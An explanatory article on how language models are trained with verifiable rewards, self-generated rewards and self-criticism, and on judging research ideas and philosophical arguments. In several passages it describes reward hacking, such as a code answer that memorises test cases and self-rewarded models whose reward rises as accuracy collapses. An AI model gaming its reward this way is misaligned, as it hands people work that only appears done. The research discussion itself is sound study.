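# Verifiable rewards and human validation: how to reward scientific and philosophical output that cannot be checked

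## What is a verifiable reward, and which outputs lack one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program produces an output, the output receives a score, and the training procedure changes the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Since late 2024, AI companies have relied on it heavily to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have applied it mainly to mathematics and programming, where another program, often a very simple one, can calculate the score. Nobody has such a program for new scientific ideas or philosophical arguments, so their scores have to come from people, from a substitute for people, or from the model itself.

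### Policies, samples and one step of training

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Sampling* means picking one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the output is complete. Two samples from the same prompt will usually differ. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A *reward* is a number attached to an output. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its probabilities, so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely.

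One widely used recipe for the adjustment is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy ought to do on each prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares the policy's answers with one another. For each prompt it samples a group of G outputs, obtains a reward r for each, and computes an *advantage*:

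$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 + 26?" and four samples give 43, 33, 42 and 43. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the two wrong ones. It does not identify which token caused the error in 33. A cap limits how far a single update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from an earlier copy of the model. The procedure then repeats with new samples.

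If all four sampled answers are 43, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the policy learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing when all four answers are wrong, which is a bigger problem because those are the prompts where it has most to learn. *DAPO* (2025) discards both kinds of prompt and keeps sampling until its batch contains only prompts with mixed results. The update is strongest when half the answers are right, according to an analysis in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026). With one right answer in four, the advantages are about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, so the positive advantages total 1.73, compared with 2 in the example above.

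This arithmetic has two consequences for outputs that no program can check. First, only differences within a group count, so a grader who gives every essay on free will 7 out of 10 provides no training signal, even if every essay deserves a 7. Second, the division magnifies small differences. Four essays with scores of 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.0 have advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1, the same size as those for right and wrong sums. If the grader chose that tenth of a point arbitrarily, the policy learns the arbitrary preference just as strongly.

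### Two places to get the number

The formula works with rewards from any source. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), they come from an automatic check against something outside the model, such as a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker. The name dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), which gives a fixed positive reward for a correct output and 0 for anything else. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of that paper, gives the example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* of a model that has to add up the primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a one-line script extracts the answer and compares it with 77. For code, the script runs the model's program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Lambert recalls that the method's name was going to include "ground truth", which would have been a little too narrow, because there are many correct ways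 to write a program and the check only has to recognise one of them.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a limited set of outputs, and a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then scores the policy's outputs in place of people. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, which in economics means what one gives up by choosing one thing over another. A good explanation is clear, complete and helpful as well as accurate, and there is no reference answer, such as 77, to compare it with.

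Training relies on rules rather than direct human grading because it needs so many grades. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question. That makes about 5.3 million outputs, and rules graded all of them. Over the run, the model's accuracy on a single attempt at the problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues graded philosophical critiques by hand for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), and each short critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average. At that speed, 5.3 million grades would take between 440,000 and 1.3 million hours, or several hundred people working full time for a year. Where it had no reliable signal, DeepSeek used training examples that people had prepared and ran reinforcement learning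 for only hundreds of steps, rather than attempting hand grading on that scale.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, advises developers to make a task verifiable if at all possible, and its own tasks are mostly verifiable. This is sensible engineering advice, and it helps explain why so much effort has gone into mathematics and so little into philosophy.

### Cost, delay, error and agreement

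Researchers often divide tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for instance, calls a task verifiable if there is a definitive ground truth to measure against, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Many tasks fall between these categories. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) describe prompts with several requirements, of which a response may meet only some. A forecast of tomorrow's weather can be judged objectively, but no script can check it tonight.

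Verifiability is better treated as a matter of degree. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality. The most useful questions for comparing arithmetic with philosophy are how much a check costs, how long the result takes to arrive, how often it is wrong, and whether experts agree on what would count as success.

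Building a check can take much more work than running it. Wei notes that marking a competition problem is trivial for anyone with the answer key, but somebody had to produce that key. Software that operates a computer's graphical interface needs a custom check for every task, and *UI-Mate* (2026) describes writing these by hand as expensive because the instruction, the starting state and the test for completion must all match. Its automated pipeline requires each check to return 0 at the starting state and 1 at a reference final state. A separate stage then has to determine whether the check captures the instruction or only agrees with the reference. Nobody can write an answer key in advance for a claim that is new to everyone.

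Even a sound check is harder to use as a reward when it is slow. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli (Wei's example) takes a moment, but learning whether it benefits a population takes years. DeepSeek had a mild form of this problem in software engineering, where it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively because evaluations took so long.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. That is easy to believe if the mistakes are random, since they tend to cancel over many samples, but mistakes that all lean in one direction do not. Lambert's example of a code check asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers and tests it on three inputs, 0, 1 and 10. A function that only looks up those three answers in a table would pass. This is *reward hacking*, raising the reward without doing what the reward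 was meant to measure.

Agreement differs from the other three because spending more money or waiting longer may not produce it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks where the right output depends on information missing from the prompt from tasks where people's subjective disagreement adds noise. A forecast is the first kind, since the missing information is the outcome, which will become known. Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *What Info Is Verifiable?* makes a similar distinction for contracts. People can insure against rain tomorrow, because a court can establish whether it rained, but not against feeling discouraged.

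The table shows where five outputs fall, using order-of-magnitude estimates and rough judgements. A particular proof or idea may differ a lot from its row.

| Output | Cost of a check | Delay | Error | Agreement on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum | Almost nothing | Under a second | Close to zero | Complete |
| A long informal proof | Days or more of a specialist's time | Weeks to years | Real: readers miss gaps | Near complete on correctness |
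| A forecast | Little, once the event has occurred | Until the event | Low on the event, high on the skill behind one forecast | High, if the question is precise |
| A research idea | An expert's reading, or a whole project | Months to years | High | Partial |
| A philosophical argument | Minutes to hours of an expert's time | None that would help | Hard even to define | Partial on the argument, low on the conclusion |

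The forecast is easy to check, and the check is accurate and uncontroversial, but a single result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance and sees a dry day may have been right to say 70%. The proof can move up the table if someone, or some model, rewrites it in the formal language of a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program, with no AI in it, that checks whether a logical argument establishes its claim, as a mathematician explains in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. Checking the rewritten proof is nearly as routine as checking a sum.

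A philosophical argument cannot be checked this way, for the reason given under "error". Measuring how often a grader is wrong requires the right grades, and in philosophy the only grades available come from other graders. Waiting does not help either, because few people expect a later event to show whether utilitarianism is true.

### Conceptual questions

Cooper and colleagues call questions of this sort *conceptual questions*. They define these roughly as questions that have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling them, but on which people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. Their main examples come from ethics, free will and consciousness.

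Under this definition, a conceptual question may or may not have a true answer, but nobody can obtain one to grade against. Hard questions can be non-conceptual. Cooper and colleagues put the very hard question of whether a fast algorithm exists for splitting numbers into their prime factors in this category, because mathematicians know what a proof either way would look like. They say the same of whether a given chemical causes cancer. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In the theory of voting, a proof can settle whether a list of requirements contradicts itself, but which requirements a voting rule ought to meet is a conceptual question.

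The second property gives some hope for this case. If debate makes progress, some arguments must be better than others, and Cooper and colleagues think that people can judge arguments with less disagreement than conclusions. A reward could then be given for the argument rather than the conclusion.

### Correct and worth having

A research result can be correct and still add little to understanding. This is clearest in mathematics, where correctness is seldom disputed, and can be harder to see in philosophy. In September 2026, about a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major outstanding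 problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. They write that in the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. A solution announced in a rush, with no proper write-up and no account of which ideas in it are new, can be entirely correct and lead to little of this further work.

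The statement drew over 7,000 signatures within a week, and some sharp replies. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published on the site Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections would not hold up over time. Nguyen argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take many mathematicians, as it does with human work. But Nguyen grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. The two sides disagree about how AI will affect that understanding, but neither equates a proof's correctness with its value.

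A proof checker returns the same reward of 1 for a proof that 1,234 + 1 = 1,235 as for a proof of a theorem that reorganises a field. RLVR on mathematics gets around this because people decide beforehand which problems are worth solving, and the checker only has to check the answers. A model that proposes a research idea is also choosing the question. Its reward therefore has to reflect *research taste*, the ability to tell which ideas or experiments are worth pursuing, which a proof checker can't measure.

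## Why can a model's own confidence not tell it whether a new claim is true?

A language model already computes the probability of everything it writes. Using that probability as a reward would take almost no extra computation, and would be as easy to apply to an essay on free will as to a sum. Several groups have tried this on mathematics, where they could check the model's answers against an answer key. Accuracy usually rises for a while and then collapses. With new ideas, which have no answer key, such a collapse could go unnoticed.

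### Improbable truths and improbable errors

Before a model receives any reward, it learns to predict text that people have already written. Its weights therefore encode which sentences tend to appear in which contexts. People write true things more often than most false ones, so the probability a model gives a sentence is some evidence of whether it is true. For example, a model gives "Paris is the capital of France" a much higher probability than "Lyon is the capital of France".

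A model's confidence can't separate true new claims from false ones when the evidence isn't in its training text. For much of the twentieth century, doctors commonly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A model trained on their writings would give the stress theory a high probability because it was familiar. It would give a low probability both to the true claim that a bacterium causes most ulcers and to the false claim that a fungus does. The evidence that separates those two claims came later, from patients' stomachs.

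A model's low confidence in a new claim is some evidence against it, though weak, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose one in a thousand of the claims a model finds improbable is true. If the model rejects them all, it will be right 99.9% of the time but will miss every true claim among them.

Researchers can measure the first half of this argument using models with an old training cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Each model assigns lower probability to the descriptions of events from around its cutoff date onwards, even though those events happened.

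*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) measured the perplexity of more than 2 million paper abstracts that appeared after the language models' training data ended. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability. In science, the most perplexing papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. Rewarding low perplexity would therefore penalise many breakthroughs, while rewarding high perplexity would encourage a lot of poor work. In the arts and humanities the pattern reversed, and the least surprising work was the most celebrated and cited. A likelihood reward for philosophy might therefore look successful if someone checked it against citations, even though citations measure how a field receives a paper rather than whether its argument is sound.

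The best counter-evidence comes from neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) paired published abstracts with copies in which the result had been changed, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Models identified the published version more often than human experts did. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a set of 100 such pairs from 2023, in which GPT-4 had made the changes, such as replacing "decreases" with "increases". The models were also clearly better than 171 neuroscience experts on these pairs.

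So likelihood can help to predict findings that are new to the model. The two abstracts in a pair share a topic, vocabulary and style, so most of what normally affects their probability cancels out, and the remaining difference reflects how well each result fits earlier ones. This is useful for ordinary science, but it should work least well on results that break with earlier ones. It also gives no comparable help with two research proposals on different subjects.

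### What a likelihood test can and cannot classify

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a theorem about using probability as a test of validity. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then the rate at which the model produces errors when it writes freely satisfies

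$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than |E|. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. If the test misclassifies 20% of the mixture, the model will produce errors at least about 40% of the time.

Birthdays are the main example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects the date to anything else. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training data is true.

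The theorem shows that where a likelihood test often misclassifies statements as valid or invalid, a calibrated model will also often generate invalid ones. It does not rule out other ways for a model to recognise a valid statement. Kalai and colleagues also argue that such errors are not inevitable, since a system can answer "I don't know".

### Likelihood, certainty and agreement

An *intrinsic reward* uses only the policy's own probabilities or agreement among its own samples. The table lists the three main signals. T is the number of tokens in an output y, π(y_t) is the probability the policy gave the token at position t, and H_t is the entropy of the policy's probabilities over all tokens at that position. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

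| Signal | Reward | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t)$ | The tokens in the output were probable ones |
| Certainty | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | A few tokens dominated at each step |
| Agreement | 1 if the answer is the most common among the samples, otherwise 0 | Other samples reached the same answer |

The most thorough study of these rewards is *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). It classes likelihood and certainty as certainty-based rewards, and agreement as an ensemble-based reward. It contrasts both types with external rewards that also need no human labels. Some of these come from existing text, as when a model has to predict the next passage of a document. Others come from problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

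Agreement between samples has the advantage of not depending on wording, since two differently written solutions can both end in 43. But it requires a short answer to compare. Someone could sort essays on free will by their conclusions and reward the most common conclusion. If most essays defended compatibilism, the view that free will is possible even if every event has a prior cause, training would reward compatibilism regardless of how well each essay argued for it.

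### How training sharpens what was already there

A standard form of reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

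$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each output's probability scaled according to its reward.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by e², or about 7.4, before division by Z. The first wrong answer wins a majority vote over many samples, so its probability rises to 0.5 × 7.4 / (0.5 × 7.4 + 0.3 + 0.2), or about 0.88. The table also shows the optimum for an ordinary answer key and for a likelihood reward when each answer is a single token.

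| Answer | Start | Majority vote | Likelihood | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Second wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The majority vote and the answer key use the same formula and β, and differ only in which answer receives the 1. The model's own votes contain no information about which answer is correct. Rewarding the majority answer therefore produces *sharpening*, in which probability moves towards outputs the model already favoured. If the right answer had started at 0.5, the same arithmetic would have raised its probability to 0.88, and the method would have appeared to work very well.

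A second round that starts from the new policy gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.98 and the right one about 0.01. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes some progress, the policy converges on the initial majority answer and the probability of every other answer falls to zero. They checked this on four mathematics problems with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answers started with a slight lead and only 7% to 15% of the samples, and after 50 steps they had between 98.5% and 99.8%.

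Sharpening also distorts the confidence it relies on. When a model gives an answer a 50% probability, that may be a fair estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Training that raises the probability to 88% doesn't make the answer any more likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

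### Accuracy rises, then falls

He et al. trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run rewarded answers that matched the answer key, and another rewarded answers that matched the majority vote of the model's own samples. Early on, the majority-vote run matched or beat the other on three sets of competition problems. Later, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, and it could not be detected from the reward alone.

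Training eventually failed at nearly every setting of the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples per problem. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The model collapsed sooner when more samples voted on each problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass with 8 or fewer. A vote over more samples identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so training converges on that answer faster.

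Other rewards also failed. Rewarding a model for the product of its token probabilities made its answers too brief, because each extra token lowers the product. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive, but a model can then raise its average by repeating predictable text. Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards distributions far from uniform, degraded more slowly.

The starting model mattered more than most of these choices. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a related Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under self-reward also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, so the time to collapse works as a quick test of how well a model's confidence matches correctness. Size did not protect against collapse, as Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.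 All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the step counts probably do not transfer to frontier models. But the sharpening formula has no term for size, and a larger model avoids the problem only where its most probable answers are right.

### Why self-reward sometimes helps

To test problems individually, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, with likelihood as the reward. The model's top answer went from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already had.

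But training on one problem can help with another. In a follow-up, the researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each alone. The model then correctly answered two unrelated problems it had previously got wrong. The training had sharpened its behaviour in general, and on those two problems its confidence happened to favour the correct answer.

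Runs with small training sets of 32 or 128 problems also stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Accuracy on separate competition problems improved even when the model trained on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were almost all wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers with small, local changes to its weights.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this in more detail. Some changes to the weights affect one problem, while others push every answer in the same direction, for example towards a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own answer gets only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared push gets the signal from all of them. Adding problems therefore slows the reinforcement of individual answers and gives the shared push more time to grow, until it overwhelms them. In the extreme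 case, the model collapses to giving the same answer to every problem. The critical number of problems, above which the shared push dominates, falls roughly with the square of that push's strength, so doubling the strength cuts the number to about a quarter. Removing the shared push from a small model eliminated the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

In an appendix, He and colleagues report the result that fits the simple sharpening account least well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without the answers. The original model's majority vote over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time. After training, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only sharpened the model towards its initial majority answer on each problem, accuracy could not have passed about 51%. Some majority answers must have changed during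 training, probably because what the model reinforced on one problem helped it on others. So self-reward can do more than make a model consistent. The gain still depended on the model having mostly good habits in school mathematics, and measuring the gain required the official answers.

### Can thinking replace observation?

It is tempting to conclude that a model can never learn anything by evaluating its own outputs. The argument for this uses the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states it for an unknown mechanism M, observations D, background information B and an output Y computed from D and B:

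$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B)$$

The mutual information I(M;Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about M. Whatever a model computes from old papers, it cannot get more information about an untested drug than those papers contain, so someone has to run the trial to learn more.

Closed training loops run out of new material. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a system called R-Zero for 15 rounds. In each round, a model writes questions, answers them and takes the majority answer as correct. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and later declined. Wang and colleagues also fitted a small language model to each round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. The difference reached zero in round 3, so the loop had stopped producing new patterns just before accuracy peaked. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports gains from training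 a model on problems it wrote itself, but also states that the method can only amplify existing knowledge and that errors the model makes consistently still enter training.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't account for the amount of computation required. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. In the sense of the theorem, someone who has the rules has nothing left to learn about chess. But AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started from the rules, played against itself and became stronger than any human.

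In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build a theory around this example. They define *epiplexity* as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, as distinct from whatever looks random to that observer. Computation can increase both the structure and the apparent randomness. A pseudorandom generator, for instance, increases apparent randomness by stretching a short random string into a long one. An observer with unlimited time could work out the short string, but to one with limited time the long string looks almost entirely random.

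They also trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update by a simple rule. Rule 15 produced patterns that the models learned almost at once, so there was little to learn. Rule 30 produced apparent noise, and the models learned nothing. Rule 54 produced a mixture of patterns and apparent noise, and the models kept learning from it. The three programs are about equally short and take the same computation to run, so more computation may give a model something to learn, or only noise. Epiplexity does not measure whether what a model learns is useful for a particular task.

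Deduction works similarly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. R1 needed no new facts, because the spelling already implied the answer.

These successes all relied on a definite rule. The rules of chess decide who won, so AlphaZero had a verifiable reward in every game. He and colleagues tested the role of such rules with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They asked the model to check its own solution and rewarded it when its verdict was "true". This worked much better than a likelihood reward. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered and the true success rate kept rising.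 The success rate of an instruction-tuned version started above 60% and passed 80%.

He and colleagues count this as an external reward, even though the same model does the checking, because arithmetic determines whether the answer is correct. The model has to search for the expression but can check it with a few sums. Research ideas and philosophical arguments have no such check, but a model can still make progress on them by computation, for instance by finding that two of its claims contradict each other, which shows that at least one is false but not which one.

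Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that reads an endless list of true statements and has to decide whether a language model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is impossible for most collections of possible worlds, even with unlimited computing power, because a statement missing from the list may be false or may not have come up yet. They also prove that a detector can always succeed eventually if the list includes false statements too and every statement is correctly labelled as true or false. The theorem sets no limit on how many labels this might take, and it assumes that someone can supply correct ones.

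## Can a model do better by criticising its own work?

A model can also grade its own answer by reasoning about it. In a separate step, it rereads the answer, looks for mistakes and gives a verdict, which training can use as a reward. This worked in He and colleagues' Countdown experiment, where checking an answer took only a few sums. The hope is that many other tasks are also easier to check than to do.

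Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to psychology, which distinguishes recalling something from recognising it, and to theoretical computer science, where the P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* objects that the computer-science argument should be irrelevant to language models to the extent that they work by approximate retrieval. A person checking a Sudoku follows a procedure, and the argument gives no reason to expect checking to be easier for a model that doesn't follow one.

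### How often models pick their own right answers

Suppose a model writes k answers to a question and then has to choose one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the *generation-verification gap* as

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{at least one of the } k \text{ answers is right}) - P(\text{the chosen answer is right})$$

A perfect checker reduces the gap to zero. (Some other papers use the same phrase for how much better a model checks than it produces, so a large gap is good news there and bad news here.)

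Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, measured the gap between producing a right answer and picking it out, using 86 AIME problems with eight answers to each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%). Jain reports that this recovers 36% of the possible improvement over a single answer, which implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time. Self-criticism therefore added about 7 percentage points out of a possible 20. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of the possible improvement. Majority voting did not solve the problem either.

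The gap was wider for the stronger of the two models. An outside checker helped only when it was at least as capable as the model that wrote the answers. A stronger model from another family scored 3.5 points higher than self-selection, and a weaker one scored 2.3 points lower. On 86 problems, those differences amount to three problems and two problems, so they would be weak evidence on their own, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

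Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran a much larger test, with 37 models and nine sets of tasks. They measured *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 right and 15 wrong, so 75% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 25 points. If it accepted 60% of the wrong ones instead, the gain would fall to 10 points.

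Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by models from other families. A checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were similar to those of the model it was checking. Reasoning training made models better at solving problems and at checking other families' work, but also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

This is partly because the strongest families in the study already reread their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. An error that survives one check will often survive another by the same model. But *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a further problem by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own output. The 14 models it tested, none with reasoning training, reliably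 corrected the error in the user's message, so they had the knowledge to fix it, but they often missed it in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%.

Some errors are also hard to see. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in other models'. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so the difficulty did not come only from Gemini checking its own work.

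Lu and colleagues also found that gains were largest in mathematics and logic puzzles, and smaller where an answer depends on factual recall, because checking such an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. This is a bad sign for research ideas, because whether an idea is new depends on what people have already published. A model that fails to recall the relevant paper while proposing an idea may well fail to recall it while criticising the idea.

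### Judging whether a research idea is new

A *judge model* is a language model that grades or compares outputs. In an early test, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 79 researchers to review ideas written by experts and by AI, then tested whether judge models could separate the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter. The best judge, built on Claude 3.5, was right 53.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time by a similar measure. Those models are long obsolete, but low agreement among reviewers still makes judges hard to test.

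Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, dealt with disagreement between reviewers by keeping only cases where they nearly agreed. Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Schopf and Färber converted the reviewers' novelty scores to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"). They then gave each of seven models an idea, a description of the scale, and the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average.

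GPT-5 did best, with a macro F1 score of 17.2 out of 100, but picking scores at random would give about 18.5 on this test set. Macro F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives a certain score with how many of the ideas deserving that score it finds, averaged over the five possible scores. Always answering 3 would miss the reviewers' score by 0.86 points on average, while the best models missed it by 0.93. No model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas in the lowest category.

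Yet the models' written justifications were good. GPT-5 covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what earlier work had already done, and it almost never made up a point. The models found the relevant considerations but failed to turn them into scores that matched the reviewers'.

The test is a little unfair to the models because it uses a five-point scale that the reviewers never used. Schopf and Färber created it by averaging the reviewers' scores and dividing the range into five intervals, and the models had no examples showing where the cut-offs fell. A model could therefore rank ideas well and still do badly on this test, even though ranking is what matters for a training method such as GRPO, which compares outputs within a group.

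*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested comparative judgements, using newer models. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent computer-science papers. A model reads the earlier papers that a question builds on and writes five questions of its own. In 50 cases, two experts and two judge models compared the published paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and decided which was less obvious. The experts did not know which was which.

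| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but an expert and a judge model agreed in only 22% to 40%. A bias towards its own phrasing cannot explain Gemini's verdicts, since Gemini had worded the published questions.

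The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges about this, both favoured the published question in more than 80% of cases. These answers matched Expert 1's choices about non-obviousness 72% to 76% of the time, but Expert 2's only about half the time. The judges could therefore detect narrowness, but did not count it against a question's novelty. A new prompt led Gemini to write broader questions but lowered their novelty scores, so training on those scores could well have made the questions narrower.

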